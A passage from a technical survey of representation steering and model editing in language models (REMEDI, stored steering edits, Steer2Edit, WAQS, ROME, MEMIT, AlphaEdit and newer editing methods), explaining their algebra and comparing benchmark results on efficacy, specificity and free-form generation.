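Yuan and Vlachos (2026) tested this problem in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, though they steered reasoning rather than entities. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). It answered "entailment" almost every time and missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test set. For example, it accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice.

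Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the model's average hidden state on wrong answers from its average on correct answers, both at layer 13 of 16, and added the resulting vector as the model wrote its response. When they did this only on contradiction problems, accuracy rose to 100%. They then added the same vector on problems that the model already solved, such as inferring from "Alice is a friend of Bob" that Bob is a friend of Alice. Accuracy on 500 of these problems fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times, which suggests that the vector had not repaired the model's reasoning.

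Further checks also indicated that the vector had changed the model's preferred label but not its reasoning. On three other reasoning tests, adding a constant to the label word's score gave the same accuracy as adding the vector. Adding the vector only at the final label gave the full improvement on contradictions, while adding it only during the written reasoning gave none.

This outcome was almost inevitable, because the correct answers used to build the vector ended in one label and the wrong ones in the other. The size of the collapse is also less certain than it looks. Yuan and Vlachos's comparison of strengths lists 100% accuracy from 0.25 to 1 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used, although they write that no strength fixes the contradictions without ruining the other answers.

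REMEDI is less exposed to this problem because it acts on the entity's name, usually some way before the answer, and leaves many layers to process the shift. But describing the footballer as "quarterback" four times looks like the same kind of failure. An early shift can still fail. When Yuan and Vlachos moved their shift to layer 2, accuracy rose by only 15 percentage points and the model got 3,465 previously correct answers wrong.

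For entities, a comparable test is to change one attribute and check that the others stay the same. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) copy part of one entity's hidden state into another's. If they copy the part of Tokyo's state that represents its continent into Paris's, the model should complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia" and still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". They call the success rates on these two kinds of prompt Cause and Isolation, and average them. *MIB* (2025) confirms that copying the whole state fails this test, because every attribute changes. The best method Huang and colleagues tried finds a small set of directions in the hidden state by training on both requirements together. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) still uses this method to separate a city's language from its country, time zone and other attributes.

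REMEDI's training has no such requirement. L_KL limits changes to the model's predictions for the words between the name and the answer, but not to its answers to other questions about the same entity. That may be part of the reason why the model stopped treating Wiener schnitzel as food.

Another way to judge a shift is to compare it with changes in ordinary runs. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began by demonstrating a genuine change of content. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write down the state of a small puzzle after each move, then altered the hidden state behind one written token without changing the visible text. The model applied the next move to the altered value 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

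Shih and colleagues got a different result with a common type of steering vector, testing one for English-to-Spanish translation in Llama and one for putting verbs into the past tense in Qwen. Both vectors worked, but they were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical difference between the model's hidden states with correct examples and with scrambled ones. When scaled down to that difference, they had almost no effect. The study covered only one task per model and shifted hidden states at the end of the prompt, so the result may not apply to entity names. Causal tracing gives some reason to think it doesn't, because restoring a single natural hidden state at the end of a name had a large effect.

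REMEDI's shifts for famous entities were also large, often several times the size of the state they altered. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the edited state may need to be large for later tokens to attend to it. For the unfamiliar people in the biographies, the shift was much smaller than the original state. The occupation experiment is therefore better evidence that a modest change to an entity's vector can make the model express a fact in its text.

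## When can a run-time shift be written into the weights?

REMEDI can give Anita an occupation for a single run. Making the change permanent requires weights that produce the shifted state without intervention at run time. For two simple kinds of shift, a line of algebra gives those weights exactly. But both kinds act on every input, so they suit a general behavior, such as giving short answers, better than a fact about one person. Other recent methods store more selective shifts in the weights, mostly by approximation.

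### Offsets and scaling

For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs could have a weight matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 3) and a bias b of zero. The input h = (1, 1) then gives the output Wh = (3, 3). If the first output number measures brevity, meaning how strongly the state pushes the model toward a short answer, then the direction d = (1, 0) represents brevity.

A constant offset adds the same vector, say (2, 0), to every output, which is the same as setting b to (2, 0).

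Scaling changes the amount of brevity already in the output. The product dᵀWh measures that amount (here 3), multiplying it by d turns it back into a vector (3, 0), and a number a sets how much of this vector to add:

Wh + a d dᵀWh = (W + a d dᵀW)h

The new matrix is therefore W′ = W + a d dᵀW, where d must have length 1. A positive a strengthens the feature, a negative a weakens it, and a = −1 removes it. In the example, a = 0.5 changes the first row of W from (2, 1) to (3, 1.5) and leaves the second row alone.

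| Input | Original output | With offset (2, 0) | Strengthened (a = 0.5) | Removed (a = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (5, 3) | (4.5, 3) | (0, 3) |
| (−1, 2) | (0, 6) | (2, 6) | (0, 6) | (0, 6) |
| (−1, 1) | (−1, 3) | (1, 3) | (−1.5, 3) | (0, 3) |

Amplification can't create a feature that is absent, so the input (−1, 2), which produces zero brevity, stays at zero. If the component is negative, as for (−1, 1), amplification makes it more negative, which is the wrong direction. An offset works in all three cases, but it adds the same amount to every input, so it can change one text too much and another too little. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) gives this as a reason to scale the shift by each input's component when reducing social bias.

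Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, stored a brevity edit in five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to see how later training affected it. They computed d by taking the average hidden state for prompts that asked for a brief answer and subtracting the average for prompts that drew long ones. They then amplified d with a separate strength a for each layer. Setting a = 1 in every layer had produced degenerate text in early tests. The edit reduced mean answer length from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on 300 test prompts. These prompts all asked for a very brief summary, so d was already present for the edit to amplify, and the experiment didn't test whether the edit would shorten answers to ordinary questions.

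### Where the algebra runs out of places to store things

An offset can be written into the bias but not into the weight matrix. A matrix change that adds (2, 0) to the output for the input (1, 1) must add (−2, 0) for the input (−1, −1), so it can't add the same vector for every input. Xu and colleagues treat the offset as a change to the bias. Glass and colleagues write that it "cannot be absorbed into weights", but they mean the weight matrix, so the two accounts differ only in wording.

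Many current models have no bias in the relevant layers, but one can be added. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) includes code that attaches a trainable vector to the output of each layer in a Qwen2 model. Anyone who runs the modified model needs the changed layer code as well as the weights.

The alternative is to approximate the offset by adding a matrix to the weights that produces the right shift for typical inputs. If the typical input is (1, 1), a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 0) shifts the output by (2, 0). But the shift is half as large for (−1, 2) and zero for (−1, 1).

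Scaling has a different problem, because the previous hidden state reaches a layer's output without passing through a matrix. *WAQS* (Zhu and Khalili, 2026) points out that this leaves nowhere to store a transformation of the whole state at one layer. Editing the MLP matrix scales only the MLP's contribution. Complete removal of d avoids this problem because an editor can remove d from every matrix that writes to the hidden state, including the embedding matrix, so that no component contributes anything along d.

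### Why these edits reach every entity

For a given attribute, REMEDI's shift is a constant offset. If the shift that makes John an oboist were stored as a bias, it would make everyone else in the text an oboist too.

Scaling a direction is more selective, but it affects every entity whose representation has a component along that direction. Weakening a direction that represents being in Paris would affect the Louvre as well as the Eiffel Tower. Strengthening a direction for Rome would affect the Colosseum much more than the Eiffel Tower, whose representation presumably has no such component.

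A general rank-one change, ΔW = v kᵀ, can be more selective. It adds v to the layer's output in proportion to kᵀh, so k determines which inputs h the edit affects. To change only one entity, kᵀh must be large for that entity's hidden state and small for everything else. ROME tries to find such a k. The methods below target general behaviours and choose k, or its equivalent, differently.

### Steer2Edit

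Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a steering vector v and split the edit among individual attention heads and MLP neurons. Each component with matrix W gets the change

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ, where k̂ points along Wᵀv

and v̂ is v scaled to length 1. They choose this k̂ so that the edit is strongest on the inputs for which the component already contributes most to v. Substituting it into the formula gives a multiple of v̂ v̂ᵀW, so Steer2Edit is the scaling edit from above with a separate strength for each component.

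That strength depends on the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output. Steer2Edit strengthens components that point along v, weakens those that point against it, and leaves those with similarity near zero unchanged. The method therefore assumes that a component's average alignment with v indicates its role in the behaviour, and that the way it already responds to different inputs is the right pattern to strengthen.

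Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on two models for each of three tasks: refusing harmful requests despite attempts to trick the model, preferring true answers, and shortening written reasoning. They compared it with three run-time methods at equal performance on unrelated tasks such as maths and programming. Steer2Edit beat the strongest run-time method by an average of 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening reasoning. The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mainly on a few attention heads, while those for reasoning length were spread over MLP neurons in many layers. This may explain why the two run-time methods that act at a single layer hardly shortened the reasoning.

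### Training-free task vectors

An ordinary task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original weights. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, construct a substitute without fine-tuning:

ΔW = α s (Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ) σᵢ vᵢ)ᵀ

Here s is the steering vector scaled to length 1, α is the strength, and μ is the layer's average input on the examples used to find s. The σᵢ and vᵢ come from the singular value decomposition of W. Each vᵢ is an input direction, and σᵢ is how strongly W responds to it. The sign orients every vᵢ towards μ, so the edit always pushes the average input towards s. When α is 1, the edit has the same overall size as W. The main assumption is that future inputs resemble μ, because an input that points the opposite way is pushed away from s.

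Perin and colleagues compared this edit with a run-time vector and Steer2Edit on three undesirable traits. The table gives their results for increasing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Method | Sycophancy score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Unedited | 3.6 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
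| | Run-time vector | 63.9 | 67.3 | 75.4 |
| | Steer2Edit | 81.4 | 63.4 | 73.8 |
| | Training-free task vector | 94.6 | 68.2 | 74.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Unedited | 4.4 | 71.8 | 78.5 |
| | Run-time vector | 90.5 | 71.6 | 75.7 |
| | Steer2Edit | 50.4 | 65.4 | 72.0 |
| | Training-free task vector | 89.8 | 71.8 | 77.5 |

For each method, Perin and colleagues chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept the text coherent, so a weaker Steer2Edit setting might have reduced MMLU scores less. Across all three traits and both models, strengthening a trait with their own edit lowered scores by at most 1.1 points on MMLU and 4.4 on GSM8K. Subtracting the edit suppressed the trait. When a prompt told Llama to make things up, for instance, subtracting the edit lowered its hallucination score from 97.5 to 1.9, while the run-time vector lowered it to 79.1.

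Perin and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer or strength explained why the stored edit outperformed the run-time shift it came from. They applied both methods at layer 16 over a range of strengths, and the stored edit still gave a better trade-off between trait score and MMLU. They suggest that the advantage comes from encoding the shift in the weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because adding ΔWh at run time gives exactly the same output as adding ΔW to W. A more likely reason is that the shift produced by the stored edit varies with the input, while the run-time vector was constant.

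### WAQS

Zhu and Khalili's method also varies the shift with the input, but it needs no approximation where a linear layer produces the hidden state. They train a quadratic probe, which scores a hidden state x as

f(x) = xᵀPx + wᵀx + c

The score rises fastest in the direction 2Px + w. Moving x that way with strength α gives

x + α(2Px + w) = (I + 2αP)x + αw

where I is the identity matrix. If x came from a linear layer, multiplying W and b by (I + 2αP) and adding αw to the bias stores the whole shift. The result combines a generalised form of scaling with an offset, so a model without biases still needs a place for αw. Zhu and Khalili also prove a limit: if the shift follows the slope of a smooth probe, it can be stored this way only if the probe is quadratic or simpler.

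The method relies on the assumption that raising the probe's score changes the model's behaviour, which isn't guaranteed for any probe. On questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama-2-7B gave answers that were both true and informative 20.4% of the time with WAQS, compared with 18.8% with a constant vector made from a difference of averages. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 20.7% and 16.4%.

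Zhu and Khalili then replaced the varying shift in Llama with its average, and the score fell from 20.4% to 13.5%. This supports the idea that adapting to the input matters, although the difference-of-averages vector did nearly as well as WAQS without adapting. Llama also predicted ordinary text less well with WAQS, with a loss of 2.41 compared with 2.17 for the constant vector. In Gemma, WAQS had the slightly lower loss. In a separate test of refusals in Llama, MMLU accuracy with WAQS was within 0.1 points of the result with constant vectors.

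### Turning a prompt into weights

In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025) look for a weight change that can replace an instruction such as "Multiply the numbers". They run the model with and without the instruction and record how the attention output changes at each token. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a separate weight change for each token can reproduce the instruction's effect exactly. Mazzawi and colleagues replace these with one change for all tokens. They use the average difference in attention output as an offset and fit a matrix change by least squares to reproduce the individual differences as closely as possible. The method assumes that a change fitted to a few examples will also work on new inputs.

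They tested it on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. This model's MLP output layer has no bias, so they fitted the offset into the layer's matrix when testing new facts. They compared the method with the original prompt, not with a run-time vector.

| Task | Original model with prompt | Patched model without prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply three digits | 100% | 100% |
| French word to English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
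| Country to capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| 32 invented dictionary entries | 100% | 91% |

The dictionary test is the closest to editing facts about entities. Accuracy was 91% on questions worded like those used to make the patch but fell to 42.7% with different wording, so the way the patch stored the entries depended heavily on phrasing. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. They tested only the tasks they patched in, so it is unknown whether the patches harmed other abilities.

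### Are steering and weight changes the same thing?

Xu and colleagues put steering, LoRA and changes to selected weights into one formula:

new state = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

Steering changes only b, LoRA only W, and local fine-tuning can change both. The multipliers m₁ and m₂ set the strength.

Varying the strength of all three in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B produced similar curves. The models' preference for the target concept rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off. Their ability to give a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and declined in both directions. Storing a shift as a weight change therefore doesn't remove the trade-off between control and quality.

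But the formula describes a single linear layer, and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the equivalence doesn't hold for a whole block. A simplified block outputs x + F(x), its input plus the MLP's output. Suppose F(x) equals x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. The inputs −1 and 1 then produce −1 and 2. An editor who wants the block to output F(x) alone needs 0 and 1 instead. Rescaling F can't change the first output, because F(−1) is 0. Steering after the block with a linear map multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so it can't turn −1 and 2 into 0 and 1. Combining the two methods works if there is a spare dimension. The weight change copies F(x) into that dimension, and steering then replaces the original output with the copy.

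In practice, the gap between run-time shifts and weight changes may be modest. Adila and colleagues trained input-dependent shifts after each block, using 0.04% as many trainable parameters as full fine-tuning. On average across tasks, the shifts came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy. Training shifts and weights together improved on the better of the two by up to 3.8%.

### What storing a shift changes in practice

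Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, recommend changing the weights when the new behaviour should be general and lasting, and steering when it should be temporary or depend on the context. They base this on earlier studies, not new experiments. The two methods differ partly in convenience.

An edit stored in an existing weight matrix or bias adds no computation when the model runs. A constant run-time offset adds only one addition for each number in the hidden state. Fitting the offset into the software is probably the bigger burden. Sun and colleagues note that optimised systems for running models expect a fixed sequence of operations, which run-time steering interrupts.

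Writing a shift into the weights fixes its strength, unless the owner keeps the weight change ΔW in a separate file, as with an unmerged LoRA. The owner can then still scale it up or down.

**Reversibility.** Anyone who knows d and a can easily reverse a stored scaling edit. In the two-dimensional example, dividing the first row (3, 1.5) by 1.5 gives back (2, 1). If the edit removes the component along d completely, that row becomes (0, 0), and nobody can recover the original from the edited matrix alone. Most other stored edits can be reversed by subtracting a saved copy of the edit.

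*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (Manev, 2026) compared run-time and stored changes on facts about entities. Some questions, such as what nationality a person with two passports has, have several valid answers, and a model's choice can depend on the language of the question. Manev tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions as it would in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. One method added a steering vector at run time. Another trained a LoRA adapter on the same pairs of answers by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes one answer more likely relative to another. A third told the model to take the perspective of someone from the relevant language group.

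Manev compared a steering vector, an adapter and a prompt by measuring the distance between the English and target-language answers, where 0 means identical distributions. Across nine combinations of language and training pairs, the adapter reduced the distance in all nine, and the steering vector and the prompt each reduced it in eight. In one German test, the distance fell from 0.524 to 0.436 with the vector, 0.458 with the adapter and 0.396 with the prompt.

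Only the prompt's effect carried over to a wider set of questions about everyday culture. The unedited model chose the answer typical of the target culture 32.7% of the time, compared with 86.0% with the prompt, 33.3% with the vector and 32.7% with the adapter. The prompt had an advantage because it directly asked for that perspective, but the result also suggests that the vector and the adapter had changed a narrow set of the model's answers rather than its general outlook.

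The vector did the most damage to answers about ordinary facts, which had needed no correction. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made answers worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, while the adapter barely changed the answers. This would be expected if a constant offset reaches every input and a matrix change can be more selective. But Manev trained the adapter and computed the vector from averages, so the difference may come as much from the training as from where the change is stored.

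## How can the weights be changed so that only one entity is affected?

ROME edits one entity by making a rank-one change v kᵀ to the weights, where k is meant to single out that entity and v leads the model to the new answer. MEMIT and AlphaEdit extend the method to thousands of facts. All three scored close to 100% on the usual tests when they were introduced, but their scores are much lower when the model has to write the answer by itself.

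### The MLP layer as a memory

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) describes the memory neuron by neuron. Each neuron i in an MLP layer has a vector kᵢ in the first matrix and a vector vᵢ in the second, and the layer's output is

MLP(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming state and f is the non-linear function. The proposal is that each kᵢ detects a pattern in the text and that vᵢ represents the tokens likely to follow it.

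Meng and colleagues treat the neurons together, taking the whole list of activations f(x · kᵢ) as a single key k. The Eiffel Tower's key therefore has thousands of entries, one for each neuron. The second matrix W turns this key into a value, v = Wk. W can store many such pairs at once, but only approximately. If the keys are the columns of a matrix K and the values are the columns of V, the best W minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². On this view, no neuron has to be specific to the Eiffel Tower, and an editor can add a pair by adjusting W as a whole.

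### How ROME writes a fact

ROME changes W in a single layer.

1. **Find the key k\*.** The editor runs the model on the entity's name after each of 50 random texts, 2 to 10 tokens long. k\* is the average of the activations at the last token of the name.
2. **Find the value v\*.** With the weights frozen, the editor puts a trial vector z in place of the MLP's output at that token and adjusts z by gradient descent. One part of the loss falls as the new object becomes more likely, for example "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". The other part penalises changes in how the model continues "The Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still treats it as a tower. The best z is v\*.
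3. **Store the pair.** The editor changes W so that it returns v\* for k\*.

After the second step, ROME has only a run-time shift, much like REMEDI's but fitted to one fact. The third step makes it permanent. The new matrix W′ should return exactly v\* for k\* and otherwise disturb the stored pairs as little as possible:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k\* = v\*

The original W already minimises the error without the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero with the constraint in place gives (W′ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, where C = KKᵀ and Λ is an unknown column. The change is therefore Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. Requiring W′k\* = v\* fixes Λ, and the result is

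W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The column v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the desired output for k\* and the layer's current one. The row (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ determines how much of that gap the edit adds to the layer's output for each input, and the denominator ensures that the edit adds the full gap for k\*.

Nobody has a list of the keys a model stored in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the keys that appear when the model processes a sample of Wikipedia. C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction. Multiplying k\* by C⁻¹ shrinks the parts of the key that many other inputs share and keeps the distinctive parts. This protects the layer's behaviour on text like the sample on average, but doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will be unaffected.

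From then on, whenever the model reads the entity's name, the edited layer adds roughly v\* − Wk\* to the hidden state at the name's last token. Because k\* comes from the name alone, this shift also occurs in questions that aren't about location, such as one about the Eiffel Tower's architect. The "is a" term in the loss is meant to limit what else the shift changes.

### How an edit leaks to other entities

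Suppose W and C are both the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and v\* = (3, 1). The layer currently returns (1, 0) for k\*, so the gap is (2, 1). The denominator is 1, and the update adds a matrix with rows (2, 0) and (1, 0).

| Key | Cosine with k\* | Output before | Output after | Share of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited entity | 1 | (1, 0) | (3, 1) | 100% |
| (0.9, 0.44), a similar entity | 0.9 | (0.9, 0.44) | (2.7, 1.34) | 90% |
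| (0, 1), an unrelated entity | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0% |

An entity whose unit-length key has a cosine of 0.9 with k\* receives 90% of the shift meant for the edited entity. For example, if the Louvre's key is this close to the Eiffel Tower's, an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome also shifts the Louvre's representation 90% as far in the same direction.

A realistic C reduces this. For example, the Eiffel Tower could have the key (0.95, 0.32, 0) and the Louvre (0.95, 0, 0.32), where the first number represents something all Paris landmarks share. Their cosine is still 0.9. If ordinary text uses the first direction nine times as heavily as the others, as measured by C, the Louvre receives about 50% of the Eiffel Tower's shift instead of 90%.

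For single ROME edits, half a shift usually isn't enough to change an answer. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, specificity fell from 78.1% to 75.4%, with 100% efficacy and 96.4% generalisation. In one example, they edited the model to say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. It then wrote that he collaborated with the physician Joseph Lister and had invented the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in astronomy. After plain fine-tuning on the same fact, the model described Millikan's field as the study of the human mind.

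The algebra suggests why fine-tuning affects other entities more. For one token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is also a column times a row, but the row is the key without C⁻¹. Fine-tuning also changes W for the keys of every token that affects the answer, including words such as "in" that also appear in prompts about other entities.

### MEMIT: many facts, several layers

ROME edits one fact at a time, and applying it repeatedly damages the model. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that ROME worked well on GPT-J for 10 edits and began to degrade at 32. The paper introduced MEMIT to replace ROME for large batches of edits.

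MEMIT stacks the new keys into a matrix K₁ and the desired values into M₁, and looks for the matrix with the smallest total squared error over old and new pairs together. The solution is

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = M₁ − WK₁

R contains the gaps for all the new facts. C₀ is ROME's covariance estimate multiplied by λ, typically 15,000, which sets how much the old knowledge counts.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new pair to hold exactly, while MEMIT only penalises any remaining error. In the two-dimensional example, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT's formula closes only half the gap, so the layer returns (2, 0.5) for k\* instead of (3, 1). This compromise allows thousands of facts to share one matrix, but ROME generalised better to paraphrases when there were only a few edits.

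MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J (counting from zero). It first finds the hidden state that the entity should have after layer 8. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the required shift, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT edits the layers in ascending order and recomputes the keys before each one, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next.

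After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9% for efficacy, 88.6% for generalisation and 73.7% for specificity, compared with 83.5% specificity in the unedited model. The edits took about seven and a half hours. ROME scored about 50% on all three measures, which is what guessing would give. Fine-tuning reached 99.4% efficacy, but the model's text became severely repetitive.

### AlphaEdit: using only the free directions

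C makes leakage expensive, but it does not forbid it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to rule it out for knowledge the model should keep. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and find the directions that these keys hardly use, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. A projection matrix P keeps those directions and deletes the rest. AlphaEdit then allows only updates of the form ΔW P. If the deleted directions contain all of K₀, then

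(W + ΔW P)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer's output for every one of those facts stays the same. Two further terms in the objective keep the update small and protect facts from earlier edits.

In the three-dimensional example, suppose the stored keys, including the Louvre's, use only the first and third directions. P then keeps only the second direction, where the Eiffel Tower's key has 0.32 and the Louvre's has 0, so the Louvre no longer receives any of the shift. But without the term that keeps the update small, the update has to produce the Eiffel Tower's whole shift from that 0.32, so it must be about three times as large as before. An entity missing from the sample, with a key of (0, 1, 0), would receive about three times the shift intended for the Eiffel Tower.

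This may partly explain why AlphaEdit's results are good but fall short of what its theorem guarantees. After 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B in batches, Fang and colleagues report 98.9% efficacy and 94.2% generalisation, while MEMIT scored about 65% on both. Specificity was 67.9%, better than MEMIT's 51.6% but well below the unedited model's 89.5%. The theorem covers only the sampled keys, and the neighbours in CounterFact may not be among them.

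Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained almost the same efficacy, generalisation and specificity as the original study on the models it used. Among newer models, AlphaEdit reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B and 49% on Phi-3, where it barely changed anything. They suspect that efficacy was low because Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output after the edit has changed it, and because Phi-3's merged weight matrices cause errors in the step that finds the entity.

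More worryingly, the edited models wrote incoherent text, partly because of a fault in the released text-generation code that also affected unedited models. Replacing that code appeared to fix the unedited models but not the edited ones, and Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the edit or another fault was the cause. Efficacy and generalisation were still near 100% even though the text was unusable, because on CounterFact those scores only compare the probabilities of two answers.

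### Does an edited model write the new fact?

Many editing studies score the model's answers with teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each later one. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model is given "Wilhelm Conrad" before it predicts "Röntgen", even if it would have written a different name. The test also stops once the output is as long as the correct answer.

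Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, compared the usual test of editing with ordinary question answering. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and edited models to correct their wrong answers, one edit at a time. In the realistic test, the prompt included task instructions, the model wrote until it stopped naturally, and another language model judged the answer. Average success for Llama-2-7b-chat was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual test. On older test sets, average success across methods and models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

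The averages hide large differences between methods. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on QAEdit:

| Method | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ROME (corrected version) | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 56.0% |
| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

The ROME row uses R-ROME, which fixes an inconsistency in how the original code computed keys. WISE keeps edits in a copy of the memory and sends each question to either the original or the copy.

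The score of GRACE, the codebook method, fell the most. Adding task instructions to the prompt alone cut it from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing, presumably because the instructions move the hidden state outside the radius of the stored key.

Teacher forcing is the smaller part of the problem for ROME. When Yang and colleagues changed one condition at a time in a sample of 3,000 questions, letting the model continue from its own tokens lowered ROME's score from 98.5% to 96.7% without instructions and from 93.0% to 85.1% with them. Letting the model write until it stopped naturally lowered the score much more, from 95.4% to 47.8% without instructions and from 78.3% to 55.6% with them.

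The edited models often gave the right answer and then spoiled it by continuing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, gave the target answer "April 1st" and continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". So ROME usually gets the new object into the text. The 38.5% figure measures whether the whole answer is correct, which is a more demanding test and, for most practical uses, a fairer one.

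An edited model's use of the new object in its text also doesn't prove that the old fact is gone. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that the original statement often still counted as true after a successful edit, so a model could accept both Rome and Paris. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) added negated statements and fact-checking questions, which the usual test sets lack, and concluded that even leading methods often rely on shortcuts that link the prompt to the new answer without integrating its meaning. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) adds that most editing targets are shorter than five tokens, and that testing output text alone cannot verify that new knowledge has replaced the old internally.

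### Which methods lead in 2025 and 2026?

Recent comparisons mostly insert about 3,000 facts into one model, and they have renewed interest in fine-tuning. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* that earlier studies used fine-tuning badly. Those studies trained on each fact until the model had memorised it and then moved on, so later edits overwrote earlier ones. Their method, LocFT-BF, goes through the whole set of facts repeatedly in small batches, as ordinary training does, and in Llama 3 8B it changes only the second MLP matrix of layer 22.

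On 3,000 zsRE questions, with the model writing its own answers, LocFT-BF succeeded on 99.0%, AlphaEdit on 64.5% and MEMIT on 26.2%. AlphaEdit's success rate fell to about 3% on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. LocFT-BF also inserted 100,000 facts into the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with 99.8% success, but only 57.6% on paraphrases. Fine-tuning almost any layer gave near-perfect success on the edited questions, which supports Hase and colleagues' view that tracing a fact is a poor guide to where to edit it.

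But Yang and colleagues measured only general abilities, such as maths and translation, and not whether answers about other entities had changed. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) measured those changes after 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B. Its locality score is the share of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts that stay the same. This is stricter than CounterFact's own specificity measure, so the two are not comparable. The last column shows exact matches when the model wrote freely on 500 of the edited prompts.

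| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Efficacy, free writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% | not tested |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% | 66.6% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% | 99.8% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% | 99.6% |

LocFT-BF inserts nearly every fact, but it fails badly at affecting only one entity because it changes almost all the other predictions tested. Its locality was 51% on zsRE, where the unrelated questions are an easier test.

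KLOD, the method that Jeong and colleagues propose, trains the same matrix with a different objective. It stops raising the new answer's probability at 85%, and it penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all other tokens and in the model's predictions within the prompt. Early stopping alone did little, leaving locality (the share of unrelated predictions that stay the same) at 2.0%. Adding the penalty on other tokens raised locality to 41.3%, and adding the penalty within the prompt raised it to 44.8%, so more than half of the unrelated predictions still changed.

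Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, tested a harder schedule, in which facts arrive one at a time. Their method, GLIME, trains on general examples of good and bad responses alongside each edit, rehearses a few earlier edits, and blocks changes along directions that earlier edits used. On Llama 3.1 8B with the MQuAKE test set, AlphaEdit's efficacy fell from 91.2% with teacher forcing to 60.4% without it, while GLIME's fell from 93.7% to 83.0%. On this schedule, GLIME narrowed but did not close the gap that *The Mirage of Model Editing* exposed between results with and without teacher forcing.

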